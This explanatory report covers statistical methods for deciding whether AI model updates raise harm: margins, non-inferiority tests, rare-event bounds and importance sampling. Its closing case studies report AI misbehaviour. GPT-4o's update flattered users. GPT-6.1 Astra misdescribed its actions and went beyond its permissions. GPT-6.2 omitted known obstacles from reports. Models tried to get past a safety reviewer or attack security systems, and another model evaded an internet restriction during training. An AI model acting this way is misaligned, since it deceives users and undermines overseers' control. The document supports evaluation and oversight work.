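In an invented example, people have 10 million relevant conversations a year, one harmful reply in 1,000 leads to an injury, and the limit is 100 extra injuries a year. A rise of one percentage point in the rate of harmful replies would add 100,000 harmful replies and so 100 injuries. The margin is therefore one percentage point.

This is the only method here that automatically tightens the margin when more people use the model or when its harmful replies become more dangerous. But an error in any of the inputs changes the margin in proportion.

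| Input | Value in the example | Margin if the value is ten times smaller | Margin if the value is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations a year | 10 million | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| Injuries per harmful reply | 1 in 1,000 | 10 points | 0.1 points |
| Extra injuries tolerated a year | 100 | 0.1 points | 10 points |

If all three change tenfold in the stricter direction, the margin falls to 0.001 points. If they all change tenfold in the other direction, it rises to 1,000 points, so even a model whose every reply was harmful would stay within the limit.

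Errors this large are quite possible. In the earlier chest-pain example, either one wrong reassurance in 20 or one in 500 led to an injury, depending on how many people were assumed to stay at home. Tolerating 100 injuries in 10 million conversations would set the margin at 0.02 percentage points in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Small margins also require many prompts to test. In the earlier paired example, detecting a rise of 0.1 points instead of one point would take a hundred times as many prompts, or about 310,000.

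A calculation with uncertain inputs can still settle some cases. If the plausible margins run from 0.5 to 5 points and the update raises harmful replies by at most 0.1 points, the verdict is the same whichever margin is right. Critics can also see from the formula which number to challenge, which is harder when they are given only a tolerance of 0.0038.

The expected number of injuries can hide how bad the worst outcome is. An update that causes 100 sprained wrists has the same expected number as one with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people. Severity weights, like those in the ICRP's measure of detriment, would distinguish these updates. They would not distinguish 100 certain deaths from a one-in-1,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, so anyone who considers the latter worse needs a separate limit for catastrophes.

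Evaluators can estimate the number of conversations and the injuries per reply, at least roughly, but they have no special standing to say how many injuries are tolerable. Brom discusses a related choice between wrong automatic actions and unnecessary human reviews, and writes that statistics can't settle which error is worse and that the decision has to be made with whoever is accountable for the process.

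The developer of an AI model would often be the one to set the limit on harm from an update. A developer can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk, but it profits from the update while other people suffer the injuries. Users can accept some risks for themselves if someone explains them. The victim of a scam email has not accepted any risk, so a public authority that answers to the people at risk has the best claim to set the limit for harms like this. It would also need to cap the total, because ten developers that each allow 100 injuries would together allow 1,000.

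### Before or after seeing the data

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. In the earlier paired example, the rate of harmful replies rose by 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.2. Knowing those numbers, the evaluator could pass the update with a margin of 3.5 points or fail it with a margin of 1 point. Drug regulators therefore expect companies to set and justify their margins before a trial.

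Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, object that companies can rarely justify such a number. The test then gives a formal guarantee about a line that nobody can defend. In a paper dated March 2026, they propose reporting a margin calculated from the data, $\widehat{\Delta}_\alpha$, which exceeds the true worsening $\mu$ with a stated probability:

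$$\Pr(\mu < \widehat{\Delta}_\alpha) \ge 1-\alpha$$

The 95% margin is the upper end of a one-sided confidence interval. In the paired example, the standard error was 0.63 points, so the margin is 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.63, or about 3.0 points. Anyone who knows how much harm a given worsening causes can convert this margin into a limit on the damage. With 10 million conversations a year and one injury per 1,000 harmful replies, the limit is about 300 extra injuries a year. The update would be acceptable to someone who tolerates 500 extra injuries a year but not to someone who tolerates only 100.

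The evaluator still has to fix the confidence level in advance, because calculating the margin at many levels and then picking a convenient one would break the guarantee. Koobs and Koning remove this requirement with e-values, which measure evidence against a hypothesis and average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The bettor's wealth in the test by Richter and colleagues measures evidence in the same way. For every possible margin, the evaluator calculates an e-value against the hypothesis that the true worsening is at least that large. The reported margin at level $\alpha$ is the smallest one whose e-value reaches $1/\alpha$.

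For normally distributed estimates, a simple curve of this kind is

$$\widehat{\Delta}_\alpha = \bar d + SE\left(\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the observed worsening and $\lambda$ is a number that the evaluator fixes in advance. With $\lambda = 2.45$, which gives the tightest margin at 95% confidence, the margin in the paired example is 3.4 points at 90% confidence, 3.5 at 95% and 4.0 at 99%. A decision-maker can look at the margins for every confidence level $1-\alpha$ before choosing one. The probability of error, divided by the chosen $\alpha$, is guaranteed to average at most 1. Allowing the level to be chosen this way widens the 95% margin from 3.0 points to 3.5.

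Statisticians had already warned against setting margins from the data. Campbell and Gustafson pointed out that an update always passes a test against its own reported margin. Ng argued that the update would pass only half the time if someone repeated the experiment and tested it against the first margin. Koobs and Koning reply that people should use a reported margin to support decisions and should not treat it as a test.

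This is a good reason to report the margin, but evaluators still need a harm threshold. A developer who learns that an update may cause up to 300 injuries could announce that 400 had always been acceptable. To prevent this, someone has to set the tolerated level of harm before seeing the results, even if the evaluator reports the whole curve. Koobs and Koning accept that a test against one fixed margin is enough when the loss depends only on whether the worsening exceeds that margin.

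### Small losses over many updates

Developers update their models repeatedly, and each update can make the model worse by almost the full margin. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, the margin is 1 point, and each new version is 0.9 points worse than the last. If the test is precise enough, every version passes when compared with the one before it, but after ten updates the rate is 11%. With the same 10 million conversations and one injury per 1,000 harmful replies, that increase causes 900 extra injuries a year, although the margin was meant to allow only 100.

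Successive updates can each be worse by less than the allowed margin and still add up to a large decline, which drug researchers call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem in diagnostic software, which companies can change far more easily than a drug. In the paper, an update is acceptable only if it is better than the reference on at least one endpoint and not worse by more than the margin on any other.

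Even that rule allows performance to decline over successive updates. ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, found 87% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89% of the scans without one. Suppose the margin is 2 points and an update changes these rates to 85% and 89.5%. The update passes because one rate improved and the other fell by no more than the margin. If a second update changes the rates to 85.5% and 87.5%, it passes for the same reason, but the program is now 1.5 points worse on both measures than when it started.

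A company that keeps proposing bad updates will probably get one approved by chance eventually. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, performance regularly deteriorated under simple policies that tested each update at a fixed significance level. They designed other policies that limit errors over the whole series of updates, for example by controlling the expected number of bad approvals. These policies limited the deterioration and still approved most of the useful updates that the simple policies would have approved. However, the simulations assumed that the patients and the source of data stayed the same, whereas a chatbot's users and their requests can change from month to month.

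Comparing every version with the original stops small losses from adding up unnoticed, but it also lets a developer lose later improvements. If the original model's rate was 2% and an update cut it to 0.5%, a later version could return to almost 3% and still pass. An absolute limit of 3% has the same weakness. It is also more sensitive to the judge's errors, which partly cancel when evaluators compare two models. In Zhang's experiment, the wording of the judge's instructions alone would have determined whether DeepSeek V3 met a limit of 20%.

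Developers can reduce both problems by comparing each update with the original model and with the best version so far, using the same judge for all three. If they tolerate a total loss of 1 point, the comparison with the original takes only several thousand prompts, though the number grows as later versions answer more prompts differently. They could instead divide the tolerated loss among the updates they plan, but ten updates would leave 0.1 points for each, which would take hundreds of thousands of prompts to test.

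## Testing a change against the harm threshold

Once evaluators have set a margin $\delta$, they can test an update against it. Let $\mu$ be the true rise in the rate of harmful replies. Evaluators can use the same data to answer three different questions.

| Question | Hypothesis to reject | Where the whole confidence interval has to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Has the rate changed at all? | $\mu = 0$ | Above zero, or below zero |
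| Is the rise smaller than the margin? (non-inferiority test) | $\mu \ge \delta$ | Below $\delta$ |
| Is the rise larger than the margin? (minimum-effect test) | $\mu \le \delta$ | Above $\delta$ |

An ordinary significance test covers only the first question. In a non-inferiority test, evaluators assume that the update is unacceptably worse and approve it only if the data make that assumption hard to believe. In a minimum-effect test, they assume that the rise is tolerable, so rejecting the assumption is evidence of harm. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) explains that people might accept a worse model because it may be cheaper, simpler or easier to interpret, which the score does not capture.

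With a 95% interval, the second and third tests each have at most a 2.5% chance of a false claim. Some researchers use a 90% interval, which raises that maximum to 5%. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses one to test whether compressed coding models lose less than 3 points on 542 programming tasks. The choice of interval can change the conclusion in close cases, so evaluators should make it before they see the results.

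The next table applies the three tests to a margin of 1 percentage point. All the intervals are invented.

| 95% interval for the rise, in points | Has the rate changed? | Rise compared with the margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 to −0.4 | It fell | Below | The update is an improvement |
| −0.5 to 0.7 | Not shown | Below | Any rise is tolerable |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | It rose | Below | The rise is real but tolerable |
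| −0.6 to 1.8 | Not shown | Unclear | There is too little data to say anything useful |
| 0.8 to 3.2 | It rose | Unclear | The rise is real and may be harmful |
| 1.3 to 3.7 | It rose | Above | The rise is harmful |

The interval from 0.8 to 3.2 comes from the earlier paired example, in which the rate of harmful replies rose by 2.0 points over 1,000 prompts. The observed rise is twice the 1-point margin, but the data don't establish harm. If the true rise were 1 point, a result at least this bad would occur about 5.6% of the time, which is above the test's 2.5% limit. The data are much further from showing that the rise is below the margin, since most of the interval lies above it.

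A statistically significant rise whose estimate exceeds the margin has not necessarily been shown to be harmful, because the test may establish only that the rise is above zero. The paired example would count as harmful under this looser rule, since 2.0 is significantly above zero and larger than the margin of 1, but the evaluators would not have shown that the true rise exceeds 1.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that could be read either way. In this study by Amazon researchers and outside experts, non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some with a model's help and some with only a search engine. The model's help counted as "material" if its effect was statistically significant and of meaningful size. Experts sometimes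 rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed material help only for radiological weapons.

An equivalence test covers both directions of change, and evaluators establish equivalence if the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The test suits endpoints such as the refusal rate, where either a rise or a fall can do harm. A large fall in harmful replies is welcome, so a non-inferiority test is enough for that endpoint.

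An equivalence test can also show that an effect is negligible, which a non-significant result cannot. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight models whether someone had just altered their internal computation, and compared their answers with those from sham runs where nobody had. The models did no better than guessing, and Ferrara showed that any advantage was below 0.15 percentage points, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. That bound covers only the models' yes-or-no answers. One model always gave the same answer, but its stated confidence separated altered runs from sham ones with a score of 64.7%.

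### How many prompts it takes to clear an update

Suppose an update has not changed the overall rate of harmful replies, but 4% of prompts flip between harmful and safe, half in each direction. The differences between the paired scores then have a variance of 0.04. To rule out a rise of 1 point, evaluators need the upper end of the interval to fall below 1. As with the detection limit, an 80% chance of success requires the margin to be 2.8 standard errors away from the true rise, which is zero here:

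$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.04}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}100$$

With only 1,000 prompts, an update that changed nothing would fail this test about two times in three.

The number of prompts needed depends on the distance between the true rise and the margin. If the update is truly half a point worse, which is tolerable, evaluators need about 12,500 prompts for an 80% chance of clearing it. If it is half a point better, 1,400 are enough. If it is exactly 1 point worse, the true rise equals the margin, and no number of prompts will give evaluators that 80% chance.

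The required number also grows with the share of prompts that flip. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses this for models that choose among fixed answers. Two such models can differ in accuracy only on inputs where they give different answers, and software can find those inputs without knowing which answer is right. If the models disagree less often than the margin, the update cannot be worse by more than the margin, so nobody has to check any answers. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed this way. In the example with 3,100 prompts, people would have to check only about 125.

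This saving mostly disappears for chatbots, because two versions hardly ever write identical replies, so a judge has to score nearly all of them. Balachandran's guarantees also do not cover text scored by a judge.

The method certifies an update as safe if the loss is below the tolerance, but it raises an alarm if the loss is above zero. The alarm therefore returns to the first question, testing for any loss rather than a harmful one. With a tolerance of 1 point, an update that is half a point worse could correctly receive either verdict.

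Small tests often fail to clear an update because they have too little data. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a paper on AI agents that must follow set policies, fixed a margin of 0.10 for lost reward and compared six variants on the same 15 tasks. Four of the six failed only because their intervals were wider than the margin. Two runs of the same configuration moved the reward by 0.133 in opposite directions. The paper rightly treats the failures as a sign of too few tasks, not as evidence of harm.

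### The burden of proof

When the interval includes the margin, as in the paired example, the decision to release the update depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer must hold the update back if it has to show that the rise is below the margin, but can release it if critics have to show that the rise is above the margin.

The two rules can lead to very different decisions. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which an update loses 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. A developer who releases updates unless someone has detected excessive harm would release this one 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a developer who requires updates to pass a non-inferiority test.

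They also simulated an update that served 32 groups of users and caused a 2.2-point loss for one of them, just over the tolerance of 2. With 512 examples per group, the first rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the second in 2.6%. This difference is partly by design, because when the loss equals the tolerance, a rule of the first kind releases at least 95% of updates and one of the second kind releases at most 5%. An update that barely exceeds the tolerance also does little more harm than one that barely meets it. For both reasons, the example with the 20-point loss is more worrying.

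The main argument for making the developer prove safety is that it gives the developer a reason to collect more data when a test is noisy. If critics had to prove harm instead, a noisy test would help the developer, just as a small animal study tends to give a higher "safe" dose. The developer also has the model before anyone else, so it can collect the data before release. Users can usually keep the baseline model in the meantime, so all they miss during a delay is the improvement.

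The opposing argument starts from that last point, because the improvement may matter a lot. An update might stop a model from giving dangerous medical advice but also make it slightly ruder. Delaying the update until someone has measured the rudeness precisely would leave patients at risk. Such false alarms go unnoticed because nobody can name the people a delayed update would have helped.

A strict rule can also be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits, then trained them further on all ten digits. The candidate versions averaged about 95.5% accuracy, up from 94.8%, yet all of them failed the release test, which allowed a loss of at most 3 points on any digit. The test used a very cautious statistical bound and had only 35 to 37 examples per digit. To pass at the 5% level, a candidate would have needed an observed gain of about 38 points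 on every digit. A network already at 95% cannot improve that much, so a developer would learn nothing about the update from seeing it fail.

The case for requiring the developer to show that a change is harmless is strongest when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, because one wrong release can then outweigh many needless delays. For minor harms that a developer can end by restoring the old version, it is more reasonable to release unless someone shows harm. Even then, the test should have had a good chance of finding harm. In the paired example, the detection limit is 1.8 points and the margin is 1, so the test could miss harm larger than the margin, and failing to find harm would be weak evidence that the change is safe.

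Evaluators can often avoid the dilemma by collecting more data. A fresh test with about 3,100 prompts would have an 80% chance of clearing the update if the true rise is zero, and an 80% chance of showing harm if the true rise is 2 points.

### A trial that found no significant difference

The largest published trial of whether language models help beginners with risky laboratory work shows how much a non-significant result can fail to rule out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks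 that model producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four people with access to the models succeeded (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.76), but this does not show that the models gave no dangerous help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

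The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

To get more from the data, they combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimated that access to language models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. (The matching upper ends of the two intervals are a coincidence.)

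Whether such an uplift is tolerable depends on the margin, meaning the largest uplift a regulator would accept, and Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on what counts as meaningful help for novices. If a regulator had set the margin at a doubling in advance, the result would be unclear, because the interval includes both no uplift and more than a doubling. With a threefold margin, the trial would have ruled out an intolerable uplift for these models in these conditions. Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The main outcome supports that conclusion only if "substantially" means more than about 2.6-fold.

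Other results in the trial suggest that the models helped modestly. Of the people with models, 68.8% grew cells, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models completed the step. An endpoint that many participants reach gives more information than one that only nine reach, but partial progress is further from the harm itself.

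The choice of endpoint matters even more when tasks are done on a computer rather than in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This doesn't contradict the laboratory result, since a person can get a correct answer and still fail to carry out the procedure.

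Hong and colleagues tested the models available in mid-2025, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 becoming available only partway through the study. They caution that newer models and more experienced users could do better, and that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. So even a narrow interval around no effect would have ruled out a harmful effect only for the models they tested.

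### When a test finds no cases at all

Some harmful outputs are so rare that a test may find none. Evaluators can still calculate how high the true rate could be. If each of $n$ independent trials has a probability $p$ of producing the output, the probability of seeing no cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

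After 3,000 trials without a case, the upper limit on the rate is about 0.1%. If people then use the model 100 million times in similar ways, the test cannot rule out 100,000 cases, though there may be none. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one procedure released no harmful updates in 4,000 trials. They report an upper limit of 0.092%, using a slightly stricter convention, and add that this does not prove zero risk.

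The limit applies only to uses that resemble the trials. Suppose all 3,000 prompts were requests for help with a nerve agent, and one in 10,000 real conversations contains such a request. Then 100 million conversations include 10,000 such requests, and the limit allows for about 10 harmful replies, which is far fewer but may still be intolerable for a nerve agent.

Running enough trials to test for much lower rates soon becomes impractical. To bring the limit down to one in a million, evaluators need about 3 million trials without a single case, or about 4.7 million if they find one. The expected harm can be large even though no affordable study would detect it, as with cancers from low doses of radiation.

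### Estimating rates too low to observe

Evaluators can use fewer trials to estimate how often a rare output occurs if they make it more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell and colleagues applied it to language models in April 2026.

They first make an unsafe version of the model. They run the original on safe and unsafe examples, average its activations for each group, and take the difference. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes harmful replies more likely. Evaluators then sample replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it:

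$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model writes reply $x_i$, and $q(x_i)$ is the probability that the unsafe version does. The label $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge rates the reply harmful and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is the number of replies.

Suppose a model has only one possible harmful reply to a request and gives it once in 10,000 tries, while the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each harmful reply from the unsafe version has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of every 500 replies from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate of the original model's harmful reply rate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. If evaluators sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, they would find no harmful ones 95% of the time.

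Real models can produce a vast number of harmful replies, and the estimate becomes erratic if a few of them have very large weights. To prevent this, Angell and colleagues keep the unsafe version close to the original. They adjust the strength of the alteration, blend the two models' word probabilities, and sometimes use the unsafe version only for the opening words and the original for the rest.

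Estimates from 1,000 weighted samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples when five small models were given harmful requests. In the tests, weighted sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 weighted samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

The method also showed that the probability of a harmful reply can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. When they asked a model called Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. An evaluator who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have learned almost nothing about the risk to the public.

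They therefore went on to predict the worst case among requests they had not tested. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose probability of a harmful reply is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the paraphrases and predicted the other 70% well. But they split the paraphrases at random, so most of the requests in the 70% would have closely resembled some used for the estimate. Requests on new subjects would be a harder test.

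The method requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. The unsafe version also has to produce every important kind of harmful reply often enough. If the original model occasionally gives a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never gives, the estimate will usually be too low, with no warning that anything is missing.

The result also depends on the judge, because the method estimates how often the judge would label a reply harmful. If the judge wrongly labels one in 10,000 safe replies harmful, a perfectly safe model will appear to give harmful replies at that rate. When harmful replies are very rare, these errors could easily outnumber the real cases.

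The lowest estimates are the hardest to check. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of about five in a trillion for one request, but their brute-force comparison used only 10,000 samples per request and excluded requests that produced no harmful reply in those samples. The agreement they found therefore supports the method at rates near one in 10,000 but provides little evidence for it at one in a billion. They also tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, though they describe how to extend the method to reasoning models and longer conversations.

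### Several endpoints at once

A thorough evaluation covers many endpoints, such as bad medical advice, help with fraud and excessive refusal. Whether evaluators have to correct for the number of tests depends on what they want to claim.

Evaluators who want to say which endpoints have become worse need a correction, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. With five endpoints and a 5% error rate, each p-value has to be below 1%. Holm's method is less conservative. Evaluators sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. If the five values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, three are significant without a correction, two with Holm's method and one with Bonferroni.

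The same applies to separate claims of safety. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on altering the activations of models that use software tools, tests five comparisons for equivalence within 7 points. It divides the 5% error rate by five, and all five still pass. A reviewer had suggested the 7-point margin after the results were in, and the paper labels the analysis exploratory. In the study of compressed coding models, Holm's correction left two of the non-inferiority tests with p-values of 0.051, just short of significance.

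Evaluators don't need to correct for multiple testing if they release an update only when it passes a separate non-inferiority test on every endpoint. To be released, an update that is too harmful on one endpoint would have to pass the test for that endpoint, and the chance of that is at most the test's error rate, however many other tests the update must also pass.

Requiring an update to pass every test makes good updates fail more often. A good update with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Raising that overall chance to 80% requires about a 98% chance of passing each test, which in the earlier example takes about 6,300 prompts per endpoint instead of 3,100.

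When critics must prove harm, correcting the tests for multiple comparisons makes releases less safe, because each test then needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm and more harmful updates get through. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a developer who released unless a corrected test detected harm let the harmful update through 92.7% of the time with one group of users and 99.7% of the time with 32. Someone who wanted to hide a serious harm could add dozens of trivial endpoints and then insist on a correction. Evaluators can prevent this by dividing the error rate unevenly before the test, for example by reserving four percentage points of a 5% error rate for help with weapons.

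Testing many candidate versions creates a similar problem, even when the developer has to show that each one is safe. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful. A developer who tested each at the 5% level and released any that passed would have released at least one harmful candidate 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% level by 100 cut this to 3.0%. Developers can avoid such a strict correction by using separate data to choose one candidate and then testing only that one. If it fails and they modify it, they need new test data or a plan for repeated testing that they set in advance.

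## How developers and regulators draw the line

A margin only protects against faults that evaluators test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update, and none of its release tests measured the update's main fault. In September 2026 the company withheld a model because of its results on misbehaviour tests, but did not publish the standard the model had failed to meet.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

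On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began rolling it back. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before release.

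OpenAI's automated tests of subjects such as maths, coding and personality generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people who tried the update seemed to like it. Staff who spent time talking with the model were less sure, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to look for and which OpenAI had no release test for.

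The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track its progress. The testers' unease was therefore the only warning, and OpenAI had no rule for how much it should count. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and a week later said that this had been the wrong decision.

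The A/B test was a poor way to look for this harm, because flattery raises approval. Someone furious with a relative may give a thumbs-up to a model that takes their side, then send a message they regret. With more users, the test would only have measured more precisely how much people enjoyed the new version.

A trial would also have needed a huge number of users to detect rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If all of them had received the update and it had led one in 100,000 to make a seriously harmful decision, 5,000 people would have been affected, but a trial with 10,000 users would have had about a 90% chance of including none of them.

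After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests. It promised to treat deception, made-up facts, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an indirect measure or testers' opinions. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early.

These changes supply the missing endpoint and give testers more influence, but they don't include a margin. OpenAI did not say how much more sycophantic an update may be than the previous version, or how many uneasy testers it takes to stop a launch. It also did not say how often testers had felt the same unease about updates that turned out to be fine. If testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, blocking every one of those would greatly slow releases. The GPT-4o case alone can't show how reliable testers' impressions are, since OpenAI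 examined them only after something had gone wrong.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to carry out long tasks with little supervision. It planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to users.

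The model had improved in another way by becoming less "lazy", or less inclined to give up on hard tasks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. A coding agent that stops at the first error message is of little use, but too much persistence may lead it to look for a way around a password prompt.

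We therefore know which properties fell short and that at least one of them was worse than before. Neither Jain's remarks nor the press reports give a failure rate, a number of tests or a pass mark. They also don't show whether OpenAI compared the model with GPT-6 Astra, held it to an absolute limit or made an overall judgement. Jain spoke of a trade-off, which suggests that judgement played some part.

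OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has sections on obeying restrictions and on deceiving users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test of the model, in which an automatic reviewer has just refused to let it take an action. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative. It fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a weakness in the set-up to get past the reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get past the reviewer.

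Another test gave models very hard or impossible hacking exercises, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security system. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI doesn't say in that post how many tests it ran. With 100 tests and no attempts, the true rate could still be about 3%.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had called its most aligned model, did less well on a different measure. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. Both findings can be true, because a model can respect an explicit refusal and still do things that nobody thought to forbid. But they make it hard to say whether GPT-6 Astra was a safe baseline for its successors.

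OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, Bloomberg reports in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". According to the passages thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

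So OpenAI doesn't require each model to be at least as candid as the last on every test. Both new versions were worse than GPT-6 Astra at some form of reporting to the user, yet OpenAI withheld one and released the other. It may have released GPT-6.2 because the decline was smaller, because the model stayed within its authority, or because monitoring had improved. Commercial pressure may also have mattered. Outsiders would need comparable figures for all three models to tell these explanations apart.

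OpenAI seems to have treated behaviour as a reason to block a release in 2026, as it had promised in 2025. It also said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that models now had to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. But the timing makes it hard to attribute the GPT-6.1 decision to a fixed rule. On 20 September another OpenAI model had got around a restriction on internet access during training. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint, and OpenAI then paused much of its work on its most powerful models. Without these events, the same test results might have led to a different decision.

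### Ability or damage

For the most severe harms, many developers set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, AI companies agreed to say at what point severe risks would become intolerable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the evaluation group METR, which found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies and conditions for halting development in 8.

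Anterola and colleagues compare what three companies have written about cyberattacks.

| Policy | What crosses the threshold | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Which defences are reasonable, and how often the attacks must succeed |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a general goal | How many systems count as "many", and what makes an attack novel |
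| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm is severe |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | The policy has no cyber threshold | Whether any level of hacking ability would require new safeguards |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much damage would follow. To connect the two, Anterola and colleagues estimate the damage that AI adds through each kind of attack:

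$$\Delta H = N_1P_1h_1 - N_0P_0h_0$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ the share that succeed and $h$ the damage per success. The subscript 1 means with AI and 0 means without it. They then multiply the damage that AI enables by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through an online service. The factor is lower if only approved customers have access, and it can be higher if anyone can download the model, since people can then remove its safeguards.

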